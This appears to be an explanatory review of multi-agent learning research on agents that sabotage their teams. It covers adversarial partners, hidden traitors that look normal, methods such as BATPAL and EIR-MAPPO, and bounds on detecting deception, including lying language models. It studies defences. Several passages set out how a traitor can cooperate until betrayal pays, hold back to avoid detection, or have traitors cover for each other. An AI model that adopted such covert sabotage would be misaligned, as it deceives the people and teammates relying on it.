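The table compares ROTATE with two alternatives. CoMeDi is an adversarial-diversity method meant to discourage sabotage by also rewarding partners for recovering from mixed play. The other method trains the agent with partners that try to minimize its score. Foraging scores are the share of food eaten, and each dish delivered in Overcooked earns 20 points. The last column gives ROTATE's score with its hardest test partner, as a share of the estimated best possible score with that partner.

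| Task | ROTATE | CoMeDi | Score-minimizing partners | ROTATE, most difficult partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level-Based Foraging | 89.5% | 85.8% | 19.0% | 79% |
| Cramped Room | 175.1 | 145.2 | 107.9 | 34% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 251.7 | 168.3 | 258.6 | 56% |
| Counter Circuit | 83.2 | 71.7 | 64.6 | 39% |
| Coordination Ring | 115.5 | 111.6 | 77.9 | 42% |
| Forced Coordination | 107.0 | 103.5 | 36.3 | 47% |

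ROTATE had the highest average in every task except Asymmetric Advantages and also did well with an imitation of human players. This is good evidence that practice with well-chosen unfamiliar partners helps an agent work with new ones. But the last column shows that some competent, well-meaning partners still caused serious trouble, especially in Cramped Room.

ROTATE's training also includes something like an adaptive test each time it creates a new partner. The gaps these partners exposed shrank over time in most tasks. In Counter Circuit, they still typically peaked at 25 to 50 points, which is large for an agent that averages 83 with the test partners.

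Wang and colleagues deliberately left saboteurs out of all these tests. They argue that sabotaging partners fall outside the problem, because ad hoc teamwork assumes good faith, and that they make learning harder. Both reasons make sense if the aim is cooperation, but without saboteurs in the tests, ROTATE's scores don't measure how its agents would cope with one.

Practice with hostile partners seems most useful when an agent has some way to succeed despite its partner. In Asymmetric Advantages, the exception in the table, each cook has a separate half of the kitchen with everything needed to make a dish, so an agent can do well alone. Training with score-minimizing partners worked best there. That agent was strong with some of the test partners that were somewhat adversarial and weaker with the more cooperative ones. In foraging and Forced Coordination, where an agent can't score without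 its partner, the same training produced the worst agent of the seven methods tested.

### Making an adversary rational

When the agent can't succeed alone, an adversary has no reason to do anything subtle. The rational policy gradient researchers illustrate self-sabotage with a game in which the defender picks a row and the adversary picks a column. Both receive the same score. If a match is worth 1 and a mismatch 0, the game looks like this:

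| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary trained to lower the defender's score always plays E. The defender then gets −1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing, not even that C and D require different responses.

Their remedy is to require that the adversary's policy be a best response to some policy the defender could have:

min_ρ J(π, ρ), where ρ ∈ BR(π′) for some π′

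E fails this test because C or D would always earn more. The adversary can still play D when the defender plays A, since D would be the right choice against B. The defender now has a reason to play B more often, and in the only equilibrium it plays A and B equally often. It then averages 0.5 against every rational adversary, but would still average −1 against E.

Rational policy gradient applies this rule to neural networks by giving each adversary a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary is trained only to score well with its manipulator. The manipulator calculates how its own behavior will affect the adversary's next learning steps, then adjusts that behavior so that the adversary, in learning to cooperate with it, picks up habits that cause trouble for the defender. The researchers discard the manipulators after training. They have no proof that the method always produces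 rational adversaries, and it makes training take more computation.

They used it to attack a fixed Overcooked agent. In Cramped Room, the agent scored 240 in self-play but only 4.6 with the rational adversary as its partner. The agent's strategy relied on both cooks moving clockwise around each other, and the adversary had learned to go counterclockwise. Two cooks that both went counterclockwise could have worked together well, so an ordinary unfamiliar partner could cause the same failure. The agent could fix it by learning the other convention.

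The researchers also attacked several defenders in a game called STORM, in which two agents collect red and green coins and then meet. One coin is drawn at random from each agent's collection, and both agents earn 1 if the colors match and 0 otherwise. In this adaptive test, the agents could not see each other's positions. One rational adversary minimized the defender's score. The other maximized regret by looking for behavior that another agent could handle but the defender could not.

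| Defender's training | Unrestricted adversary | Rational, maximizes regret | Rational, minimizes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0 | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| Against an unrestricted adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a rational score-minimizer | 0 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Against a rational regret-maximizer | 0 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Every defender scores 0 against the unrestricted adversary because the adversary collects no coins and no player can make a match alone. Even a perfect defender would score 0, so this result doesn't show that the defenses are weak.

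The two zeros for the defender trained against an unrestricted adversary do show a weak defense, because other defenders scored above 0.7 with the same rational adversaries. This defender also scored 0 during training, when its adversary left it nothing to learn from.

Training against rational adversaries helped against the regret-maximizing attack, and it still helped against new attackers of that kind. The self-play defender scored 0.96 against the score-minimizer but only 0.16 against the regret-maximizer. The higher score is weak evidence of robustness, because the score-minimizer probably failed to find the defender's weakness.

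Requiring a rational partner also excludes some saboteurs that ROTATE's rule would allow. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* describes another game in which a partner can give up 0.1 points with its preferred teammate to make a different teammate lose an extra point. No rational partner would do this, because another action is better whatever its teammate does. But the partner could still score 0.9 out of 1 with the right teammate, so it would pass a competence threshold of 0.9. Wang and colleagues point out, however, that a rational partner may sabotage situations that its ideal teammate would never reach. Neither rule covers everything a traitor could do, and both exclude partners that openly refuse to cooperate when the task requires it.

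### Partners with other goals

In 2022, Fujimoto and colleagues urged the field to stop assuming full cooperation. They knew of only one earlier study that had put an adversary into ad hoc teamwork. They argued that an adversary may secretly control one of the agents, so training has to allow for partners that don't share the group's goal. They also doubted that any single defense would work against every attack, since nobody had found one for simpler machine-learning systems.

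They proposed that designers specify which adversaries are likely to join a team, how varied they are, and how the reward should account for their number and type. This would make the training problem well defined. But a designer who could describe the full variety of future adversaries would already have solved much of the problem of preparing for new ones.

Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, address part of this challenge. In one of their games, two agents walk to tiles on a grid. Each agent values only some of the corners, and it earns 1 point at a corner it values only if both agents go there. An agent that goes to the center alone earns 0.2 points. When the two agents have no valued corners in common, the learning agent should give up on cooperation and go to the center.

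Every method Taylor-Davies and colleagues tested sometimes kept trying to cooperate when cooperation was pointless. In these cases, an agent trained with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm chose the center less than 30% of the time. The team's own method, GRILL, learns which goal to pursue separately from how to pursue it. In a foraging game, GRILL chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, but when goals overlapped, it missed slightly more chances to cooperate than the other methods.

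Each partner in these experiments displayed a cue that revealed its goals with a little random noise, which a traitor would not do. The researchers also removed the cue from the foraging game, so that the agent could learn about its partner's goals only from behavior. A version of GRILL that practiced predicting its partner's actions then scored 142.6% more than the version that didn't, compared with 5.5% more when the cue was clear. Agents can therefore learn something useful about a partner's goals by watching it. But these partners had no reason to mislead anyone, and those with different goals did not try to do harm. The experiments tested whether an agent can tell when cooperation is worthwhile, which is only part of what it needs to deal with a traitor. Other researchers have trained teams that include traitors.

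### Can agents adapt to friendly strangers while they play?

To recognize a traitor, an agent has to learn about its partner from the partner's behavior. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can learn about friendly partners this way. In-context reinforcement learning trains a model to improve its play by reading the record of what has happened so far, without further changes to its weights. In principle, such an agent could use that record to work out what kind of partner it has.

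The experiments used a version of Overcooked in which each cook sees only part of the kitchen, the recipe changes after each correct delivery, and wrong dishes lose points. The training data came from games with 80 learned partners. The test partners followed hand-written rules, and each kept the same policy throughout.

Jing and colleagues compared three models with an agent that acted at random. Algorithm distillation learns to imitate how other agents improve as they train, the decision-pretrained transformer learns to predict expert actions, and a version of AMAGO learns to maximize the score directly.

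| Test | Algorithm distillation | Decision-pretrained transformer | AMAGO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partners, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New partners, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Even these low averages overstate the agents' ability, because some partners could do most of the work alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, teams with the most capable partners scored between 35 and 40 points even when the other cook acted at random. In one of the other kitchens, with partners that needed more help, algorithm distillation scored −18.0 and the decision-pretrained transformer −23.4, while the random agent scored 0.

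The agents also showed almost no improvement over 100 episodes with the same partner. Neither longer records nor seeing their partner's actions reliably helped the models. Larger models did slightly better but still improved little as they played. Jing and colleagues conclude that the models follow a fixed, average policy instead of identifying the partner.

This result is much worse than ROTATE's, but the test was also harder. The agents learned from recordings, saw less of the kitchen, and met only hand-written partners after training only with learned ones. They were also fairly small models trained for a single game, so the result is weak evidence about large language models. Still, it shows that an agent given a record of its partner's behavior won't necessarily use it.

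### Why fitting in is different from being suspicious

Skill at adapting to conventions carries over to new partners, at least under conditions like those in ROTATE's tests. An agent that has practiced several ways of passing ingredients can often pick up another. This could help against a traitor that relies on an awkward convention, such as the cook that moves counterclockwise. It could also help against a traitor that behaves like an incompetent partner. If robots A and B have learned to work around any robot that takes eight minutes per trip, they don't need to know whether C is slow by accident or on purpose.

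But the same practice could make other traitors more dangerous. In ROTATE's training, a bad result usually means that the agent has not yet adjusted to its partner, so the agent learns to adjust further. A and B might learn to match C's pace and arrange their charging around its delays. That would be reasonable with an honest partner, but it would give a traitor influence over more of the team's work. This is a prediction, since none of these experiments paired an agent trained this way with a hidden traitor.

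There is also a more basic reason this training is unlikely to teach suspicion. ROTATE's partners choose actions using only the current state of the game, and Jing and colleagues' test partners keep a fixed policy. In both cases, an agent can safely treat good behavior in one situation as evidence of good behavior the next time that situation arises. But a traitor can remember what it has done and change its behavior. If C carries loads perfectly for half an hour and then starts to delay them, A and B will trust it most when the sabotage begins.

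## Can a team learn to withstand a kind of traitor it has not met?

Several research groups have trained teams in which one member may be a traitor, mostly in StarCraft II battles and small grid games. A team with the best of these defenses does far better than an undefended team against traitors that were not in its training. Nobody has published a clear test of that defense against a traitor trained to beat it, but its published results include one attacker that beats it in most battles.

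### From planted traitors to beliefs about loyalty

The simplest approach is to replace some teammates during training with antagonists, which learn to lower the shared score while the rest of the team learns to raise it. RAT and RADAR, which Thomy Phan and colleagues introduced in 2020 and 2021, work this way. In an earlier method, M3DDPG, each agent trains as though every other agent were working against it. Li and colleagues point out that this can make agents too cautious, since an attacker is unlikely to control the whole team.

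ROMANCE, a 2023 method by Lei Yuan and colleagues, evolves a set of attackers that behave differently. Each attacker can interfere with any agent, but only a limited number of times per episode. Kazari and Dán tested a trained ROMANCE team in 2s3z, a StarCraft scenario with five units on each side. The team won 97% of battles with no traitor, but only 5% against a traitor that only minimized the team's reward and 6% against one that also put a lot of weight on looking normal. An undefended team won 38% against the second traitor.

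Kazari and Dán call this comparison unfair because ROMANCE prepares for occasional interference, while these traitors controlled one unit for the whole battle. Still, the comparison illustrates how a set of attackers can differ in one respect (here, when and whom they attack) but be alike in another.

Li and colleagues' method, EIR-MAPPO, gives each agent an explicit belief about who is compromised. Write θ for the assignment of loyal and adversarial types, H for what an agent has seen and done so far, and V_θ for the team's expected score under that assignment. Earlier methods in effect look for the policy that solves

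max_π E_{θ ∼ p(θ)} [min_ρ V_θ]

where p(θ) is the probability of each assignment before the episode starts. EIR-MAPPO uses the probability given what the agent has seen:

max_π E_{θ ∼ p(θ | H)} [min_ρ V_θ]

In the warehouse, robot A would at first treat B and C as equally suspect. If loads fell only on its trips with C, A would come to rely more on B. The first objective doesn't include this adjustment, so A's policy tends to be a compromise between the case where B is the traitor and the case where C is.

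Li and colleagues prove that, given unlimited time, the second kind of policy does at least as well as the first against a worst-case traitor, because the agents' beliefs converge to the truth. The proof offers less assurance when the episode is short or the traitor does nothing early on to reveal itself.

### Why preparing for the worst traitor can fail

Agents in EIR-MAPPO form beliefs about who the traitor is, but they train only against traitors whose objective is to minimize the team's score. A true max-min policy would guarantee a minimum score against milder traitors too, but that score may be much lower than what the team could have achieved.

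Suppose robots A and B know that C is the traitor and that C can't get in their way. Their max-min policy is to leave C out, which guarantees 20 loads an hour. Now suppose C drops only one in ten of the loads it carries. If A and B worked with C, the team would make 30 trips an hour. C would take part in 20 of them and drop 2 loads, so the team would deliver 28. Under the max-min policy, the team delivers 8 fewer. This shortfall is the team's regret, the measure ROTATE uses to choose training partners.

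Learned policies can also fail to meet the guarantee. In 2s3z, the EIR-MAPPO team won 20% of battles against the attacker it trained against, but only 12% against an attacker chosen to do at most half the possible damage to an ordinary team. Generalized Maxmin trains against an attacker that cooperates half of the time. Its team won 64% of battles against that attacker, but none against one chosen to do at most three quarters of the possible damage to an ordinary team.

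Kazari and Dán offer two explanations. Training can settle into a local equilibrium, as it can in self-play, so the result is not a true max-min policy. A team that has seen only slight variations of one attacker may also overfit to that attacker and fail to adjust to a different one.

### Sorting traitors by the harm they do

Kazari and Dán's own method, BATPAL, trains one team against several traitors that do different amounts of harm. It starts from their hidden-type game, which allows for traitors with many different goals, and it assumes that at most one team member is a traitor.

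A designer can't train against every private goal a traitor might have, and teammates can't see a goal anyway. They can see its effect on the score, so BATPAL sorts traitors by that effect. It begins by training an ordinary team with no traitor. Call this team's policy π₀ and its average score V_max, and let V_min be the lowest score that a traitor in a given position could force on it. The severity of a traitor's policy ρ is

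η(ρ) = (V_max − J(π₀, ρ)) / (V_max − V_min)

Severity, η(ρ), runs from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the most harm possible). BATPAL divides this range into K equal levels, and a traitor belongs to level k if (k − 1)/K < η(ρ) ≤ k/K.

The warehouse team delivers 30 loads an hour without a traitor. If the worst that C can do is to cut this to 10, four levels would look like this:

| C's behavior | Loads delivered by the ordinary team | Severity | Level |
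|---|---|---|---|
| Drops one load in ten | 28 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Five-minute trips | 15 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Eight-minute trips | 10 | 1.00 | 4 |
| Drops every load | 10 | 1.00 | 4 |

The last two rows show a weakness in the method. A robot that drops everything and a robot that dawdles belong to the same level, although A and B need different rules to deal with them. Kazari and Dán prove that traitors of very different severity must also behave differently, but the method does not guarantee that traitors within a level will.

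At each level, BATPAL searches for the traitor that does the most harm to the team it is currently training. This is an unusual search, because the traitor's goal concerns the current team while its level depends on the ordinary one. The traitor therefore has to play two separate sets of games. If l and h are the lowest and highest scores the ordinary team can have at that level, the traitor minimizes

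J(π, ρ) − λ log(J(π₀, ρ) − l) − λ log(h − J(π₀, ρ))

where π is the current team's policy. The first term is the current team's score. The other two terms become very large as the traitor approaches either edge of its level, which keeps it inside, and λ sets how early they take effect. At level 3 in the warehouse, l is 15 and h is 20.

Kazari and Dán prove that a version of this search converges under certain conditions. The proof does not cover the version they use in practice, which relies on PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. If a traitor strays outside its level, the next update pushes it back.

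The team learns at the same time as the traitors. Each agent uses a recurrent network, which can take a whole history as input, to estimate who the traitor is and how severe the betrayal is. With five agents and four levels of severity, there are 21 possibilities, including that everyone is loyal. The designer knows the right answer during training and can use it to correct the network. The agent's policy takes these estimates and the agent's observations as input.

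### What the regret bound guarantees

Let π_k be the policy with the best worst case against traitors at level k. Kazari and Dán prove that, if every agent can see the full state, the regret of π_k against any traitor at that level is at most

k(V_max − V_min) / K

In the warehouse, V_max − V_min is 20 and K is 4, so the limit is 5 loads an hour at level 1, 10 at level 2, 15 at level 3 and 20 at level 4. Leaving C out had a regret of 8 against the traitor that drops one load in ten. This is over the level 1 limit, so a team that prepared for level 1 separately would not choose that policy.

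The proof has two steps. First, no policy can score more than V_max, whatever the traitor does. Second, by definition, the ordinary team loses at most k/K of the range at level k, so the best policy for that level has a guarantee at least as good.

The second step also shows that the bound is weak, because the ordinary team satisfies it without any defensive training. The bound gives a good reason not to overreact to mild traitors, but it doesn't imply that BATPAL improves on the ordinary team. At the highest level, it allows the full loss no matter how many levels there are. It also applies to a policy built for one known level, whereas a real team has to work out the level as it plays. The case for BATPAL therefore depends on its experiments.

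### Results against unseen traitors

Kazari and Dán tested BATPAL against three attackers that no team in the comparison had trained with. ACT only minimizes the team's reward. DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to look normal, and DYN-2 puts more weight on this. The table gives win rates in 2s3z. RAP is the adversarial-population method that Vinitsky and colleagues developed for walking robots and that Kazari and Dán adapted to teams. The last column is for a team that knew which traitor it faced and had trained against it.

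| Traitor | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Generalized Maxmin | RAP | No defense | Trained on this traitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| ACT | 72% | 35% | 22% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| DYN-1 | 52% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| DYN-2 | 71% | 56% | 57% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

BATPAL won at least twice as often as any other defense against ACT and nearly twice as often against DYN-1. It clearly lost that advantage against DYN-2, the traitor that tried hardest to look normal. RAP did slightly better there, but the three-point difference could easily be due to chance, since each figure averages 50 battles for each unit that could be the traitor.

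BATPAL also did relatively badly in 2s3z against the mildest traitor from its own training. It won 66% of those battles, while Generalized Maxmin won 84% and RAP won 79% without having trained against that traitor. In this scenario, BATPAL seems to have lost some protection against mild sabotage in gaining protection against serious sabotage.

Kazari and Dán describe the results as close to zero regret in many cases, including against some unseen attackers. That description fits ACT, where BATPAL came within 3 points of the team that had trained on it, but not the stealthier DYN-1 and DYN-2, where the gaps were 31 and 19 points.

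BATPAL also mostly did best in the other tasks. Across four tasks with three unseen attackers each, it had the best result of any defense in 11 of 12 cases. In MMM, a StarCraft scenario with ten units on each side, it won 82% to 92% of battles against the unseen attackers, while an undefended team won 42% to 47%. In a foraging game, its normalized scores were low, at 0.35, 0.53 and 0.59, but still higher than the best rival's 0.26, 0.44 and 0.50.

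In a harder comparison, BATPAL and each rival defense faced the attackers that the rival had trained against, which were new to BATPAL. Kazari and Dán write that BATPAL almost always did better than the rivals, but in their figures it did better in 7 of 12 cases. Winning more than half is still impressive, given the rivals' advantage.

### Did the unseen attackers train against the finished team?

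These results count as an adaptive test only if Kazari and Dán trained ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2 separately against each finished defender. They do not say in the main text or the appendix which fixed teammates they used, but the attackers' origin is a clue.

The attackers come from *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2023). An attacker's reward is the negative of the team's reward, plus λ times a measure of how normal its actions look to its teammates. ACT is the case where λ is 0. Kazari, Shereen and Dán trained these attackers against an ordinary cooperative team that had finished learning. If Kazari and Dán followed the same procedure for BATPAL, its tests are held-out tests with one shared set of attackers.

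BATPAL's results support this reading. ACT's only training objective was to make the team fail, yet in 2s3z BATPAL won 72% of battles against it, compared with 38% against an attacker trained against EIR-MAPPO. ACT was therefore far from the worst traitor for BATPAL, as one would expect if ACT had learned to beat a different team. ACT could also have trained against BATPAL and learned badly, but then it would have been a weak test of how BATPAL handles an attacker that adapts to it.

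The 72% is therefore weak evidence of how BATPAL would do against a traitor trained to exploit it. Such a traitor could at least copy the attacker that held BATPAL to 38%, and it might find a more damaging strategy. In another StarCraft scenario, 11m, the EIR-MAPPO attacker held BATPAL to 29%, while RAP, which had not trained against that attacker either, won 49%. Both attackers were built for other defenses, so these figures are only upper limits on BATPAL's worst-case win rate.

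### Why a varied set of attackers was not enough

Kazari and Dán also changed BATPAL one part at a time to see which parts mattered. In one version, they replaced its learning traitors with four fixed ones, made with the same method as ACT and DYN, using different weights on looking normal to vary the set. In another version, the traitors kept learning, but with a simpler algorithm that could let them stray far outside their severity levels. The table gives the 2s3z results, with the last column for the attacker from Generalized Maxmin's training.

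| Version | No traitor | ACT | DYN-1 | Generalized Maxmin's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BATPAL | 98% | 72% | 52% | 50% |
| Four fixed, varied traitors | 94% | 42% | 14% | 19% |
| Learning traitors that can leave their levels | 96% | 41% | 38% | 41% |
| No beliefs about the traitor | 96% | 33% | 30% | 36% |
| Correct answer supplied | 100% | 34% | 42% | 39% |

The team trained on the fixed set of four traitors won only 14% of battles against DYN-1, hardly more than the 10% an undefended team won. This is surprising because DYN-1, like ACT, came from the same method as those four traitors and should have been fairly familiar.

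A likely reason is that fixed traitors never adapt to the defense. The team can learn a separate trick for each of the four, and nothing in its training discourages tricks that depend on small details of how those traitors behave. When BATPAL's team learns such a trick, its traitors can learn to get around it. *Learning to Contest* supports this explanation. In that paper, training against a fixed adversary also gave the weakest protection, and training against one learning defector worked about as well as training against a population of four or an AlphaStar-style league.

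But learning traitors weren't enough either. When they could leave their levels, BATPAL won only about 40% of battles against each of the three test attackers, though some of that loss may have come from the plainer algorithm producing weaker traitors. The number of levels also mattered in 2s3z, where BATPAL won 16% of battles against ACT with three levels, 72% with four and 79% with five. In MMM, the same change made almost no difference (87%, 89% and 88%). Without the test attackers, a designer could easily have stopped at three levels in 2s3z and thought the defense was finished.

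BATPAL appears to need both traitors that keep learning and a way to keep them different. The evidence comes mainly from 2s3z. In a simpler task where three agents spread out to cover landmarks, the fixed set scored 0.78, 0.59 and 0.67 against the same kinds of attackers, not far below full BATPAL's 0.81, 0.67 and 0.80.

Beliefs also mattered. Removing them roughly halved the win rate against ACT in 2s3z, but so did replacing them with the traitor's true identity and level. Kazari and Dán explain that the level describes how much harm a traitor does, not how it does it. A team told "C, level 4" may respond with whatever worked against the level 4 traitor it practiced on. An uncertain estimate that changes with C's behavior may leave the team more room to adjust, although the experiment doesn't test this directly.

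### More than one traitor

EIR-MAPPO also assumes a single traitor, which makes A's problem much easier. If A knows that at most one teammate is disloyal, catching C proves that B is loyal. With two possible traitors, A can't draw that conclusion, and the traitors can cover for each other.

Kazari and Dán extended BATPAL by treating several traitors as one combined player that controls all of them. The number of possible groups grows quickly, from 10 lone traitors to 120 groups of three in MMM's team of ten. Kazari and Dán trained a team against groups of three and then tested it with two or three traitors.

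| Attack in MMM | BATPAL | Generalized Maxmin | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT, two traitors | 32% | 6% | 24% |
| DYN-1, two traitors | 44% | 16% | 27% |
| ACT, three traitors | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DYN-1, three traitors | 10% | 0% | 0% |

BATPAL's win rate against ACT was 89% with one traitor. Kazari and Dán think three traitors make the task so hard that no method could find a good policy. If they are right, better training wouldn't help, because seven loyal units can't win while three others work against them.

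More defectors don't always make things worse. *Learning to Contest* tested teams of six in which several agents could defect together. A lone defector gained the most, with an exploitation measure between 1.13 and 1.60. The advantage almost disappeared for groups of two or more, because fewer cooperative agents were left to exploit. This limit doesn't apply to a group of saboteurs, which succeeds by leaving nothing to share, whereas these defectors wanted a larger share for themselves.

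### Other kinds of disturbance

A traitor changes what one member does. A team may also face an attacker who tampers with what loyal members see, or a change in the environment. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether teams that cope well with one of these also cope with the others. They ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, groups of drones, traffic lights and power grids. Of the 13 kinds of disturbance they used, six altered observations, six altered actions and one altered physical conditions such as mass.

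A team's results under one kind of altered action predicted its results under another kind fairly well, but predicted its results under altered observations or physical conditions much less well. Results also carried over poorly between small disturbances to every agent and larger disturbances to a single agent. Li, Mao and colleagues call these categories uncorrelated, but their statistical tests show only that correlations are weaker across categories than within them.

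The study is also less direct evidence about defenses than its conclusions suggest, because nearly all of its teams had trained only to cooperate, with different network designs and learning settings. The correlations therefore show whether teams that happen to resist one disturbance also resist another, not whether defensive training carries over from one disturbance to another. Two examples that Li, Mao and colleagues take from earlier work are more relevant. Teams trained with EIR-MAPPO resisted altered actions but remained vulnerable to altered observations. M3DDPG agents, which had trained to handle small disturbances to every agent, failed when one agent behaved very differently.

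Teams that cooperated well were usually also robust to mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe. A designer might therefore get some protection against a mild traitor by training the team to cooperate better, but serious sabotage requires a separate defense.

Learning settings make defenses harder to compare. In half of the 18 tasks, the settings affected results more than the choice of learning algorithm did, and choosing better settings raised robustness by about 35% on average. Some of BATPAL's advantage over the other defenses may therefore come from how well each method's settings suited the task, especially since Kazari and Dán had to adapt two of those defenses to teams.

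Other researchers have tried to prepare teams for coordination failures in general. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a team into two groups and attack the connection between them. They measure this connection by mutual information, which is how much one group's actions reveal about what the other group sees and does. The attack hides the observations that reveal most about the other group and changes actions so the groups stop coordinating. The split varies, so the team practices many different breakdowns.

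Lee and colleagues report that their method outperforms earlier ones under several kinds of attack and when some agents are missing. The missing-agent result is relevant to traitors because a team that can manage without a member can more safely exclude one it suspects. But their attack interferes from outside and does not involve winning anyone's trust.

Designers may also be able to make a team robust without training attackers. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) adds a penalty based on mutual information to ordinary team training and reports better resistance to worst-case attackers than max-min methods. Designers then don't have to choose which traitors to train against, although they would still have to choose which ones to test against.

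### What a team can't learn from experience

A team might learn to protect itself while it works with the traitor, instead of preparing in advance. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* proves a limit on this kind of learning. In its model, an unknown group of compromised members sees the team's plan at each step and can secretly replace its own part of the plan. The rest of the team sees the plan, the reward and what happens next, but not what the compromised members did.

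The limit arises because a team may learn nothing about the worst attack from the attacks it has experienced. Suppose the team must send C down either the left or the right corridor each hour. In one possible warehouse, C could wreck the hour's work if it went left, and in another it could do so if it went right. C has behaved perfectly so far in both, so their records are identical and no learning method can tell them apart. In at least one of them, the team will choose the dangerous corridor at least half the time on average, however long it keeps learning. The theorem holds even if the team knows that C is compromised.

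The same work proves a more encouraging result for a traitor that always does its worst. The team's total shortfall from the best possible worst-case score grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks toward zero. If the traitor sometimes holds back, the bound on the total shortfall also includes the total amount by which it held back, so a traitor can prevent the team from learning how to guard against it by behaving better than it has to. The result also assumes that the team can solve a difficult planning problem almost exactly at every episode, which nobody has shown how to do efficiently.

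Training in simulation avoids part of this limit, because the designer can make the traitors search for the worst attack, as BATPAL does. But the traitors can search only among the actions the simulator allows. If a simulated C can only drop or delay loads, A and B will get no practice with a C that puts loads on the wrong truck.

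## Does the ability to spot deception carry over to new deceptions?

A and B have never practiced with a robot that puts loads on the wrong truck, but they might still stop one if they could tell that C was deceiving them. They could look for evidence in C's behavior and, if C is a language model, in what it says and the activity inside its network. Behavior is often weak evidence, because a traitor can cooperate until betrayal benefits it. Detectors that read a model's internal activity carry over to some new kinds of lie, but they can fail if they have learned something that merely tends to accompany lying, or if the model doesn't treat its statement as false.

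### When good behavior proves nothing

Bayes' rule tells A how to revise its suspicion of C:

odds after = odds before × P(behavior | traitor) / P(behavior | loyal)

Suppose A thinks there is a 10% chance that C is a traitor, and C then carries 100 loads perfectly, as any loyal robot would. If half of all traitors would have dropped something by then, A's estimate should fall to about 5%. If every traitor would carry loads perfectly while waiting to cause harm, the estimate should stay at 10%, even after another thousand perfect loads.

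A good record is therefore reassuring only if traitors tend to start their sabotage early, and a team can't know how long a new kind of traitor will wait. Learned beliefs have the same problem. BATPAL's network learns what to infer from behavior through its training with traitors. If those traitors start their sabotage early, the network will probably learn to treat an honest start as a sign of loyalty.

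### Doing harm while looking normal

Waiting reduces the harm a traitor does, since a robot that behaves well for 50 minutes delivers loads the whole time. Kazari and Dán describe a general trade-off between how much harm an attacker does and how normal it looks to its teammates. Of the attackers they used to test BATPAL, ACT puts no weight on looking normal, DYN-1 puts some and DYN-2 puts the most. The table shows how steep the trade-off is by comparing how undefended teams did against each attacker, using win rates for the two StarCraft scenarios and normalized scores for the other tasks.

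| Task | No traitor | ACT | DYN-1 | DYN-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2s3z (five units) | 96% | 0% | 10% | 38% |
| MMM (ten units) | 100% | 46% | 47% | 42% |
| Foraging | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Covering landmarks | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

In three of the tasks, the attacker that tried hardest to look normal did the least harm. In MMM it did slightly more harm than ACT, although the difference could be due to chance. In 2s3z, even DYN-2 cut the team's win rate from 96% to 38%. A designer therefore can't count on stealth to make a traitor much less harmful.

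### How different must a harmful traitor be?

Kazari and Dán also prove a result, their Proposition 3.2, that links harm to behavior. Let ρ₁ and ρ₂ be two policies for the same team member, and let V₁ and V₂ be the team's expected scores when that member follows each one. Its teammates follow the ordinary cooperative policy π₀, everyone can see the full state, and each step's reward lies between −1 and 1. The proposition states that

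E_s[D_KL(ρ₁(s) ‖ ρ₂(s))] ≥ (1 − γ)²(V₁ − V₂)² / 2

where the average is over the states that the member visits under ρ₁. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It measures how strongly, on average, an action chosen by ρ₁ points to ρ₁ as its source instead of ρ₂. The unit is the nat, and odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

The proof writes the difference in score in terms of the values of the actions the two policies choose. No action can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), so a large difference in score requires a large difference in how often the policies choose each action. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives a lower bound on the divergence between them.

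Kazari and Dán state the result for two adversarial policies and use it to show that traitors of different severity behave differently. But the proof does not require either policy to be adversarial. If ρ₂ is the member's own cooperative policy, the difference in score is the harm a traitor does, and the bound is the minimum that the traitor's behavior must reveal.

The evidence against a traitor can be weak. With γ = 0.99, the team's score can range from −100 to 100. For a traitor that lowers the team's score by 10 points, the right side is 0.01² × 10² / 2 = 0.005 nats. If each visited state provided that much evidence, an observer would need 6.9 / 0.005, or about 1,400 steps, to reach odds of 1,000 to 1.

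Even this is too optimistic, because the first step of the proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ). The 0.005 nats is a valid minimum for the total over a whole episode, with later steps discounted, but not for the average per state. For example, in a game where the member makes a single choice at the start, the team might then earn 1 point per step if the choice was right and lose 1 per step if it was wrong. A clumsy but loyal member chooses correctly 55% of the time, for an average score of 10. A traitor chooses correctly 50% of the time, for an average of 0. All the evidence in the episode, 0.005 nats, comes from the opening choice.

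An observer would therefore need about 1,400 episodes, even if it knew both policies exactly, and the team would lose 14,000 points to the traitor in the meantime. In Kazari and Dán's own model, each episode starts with a new random assignment of types, so the evidence couldn't build up for that long.

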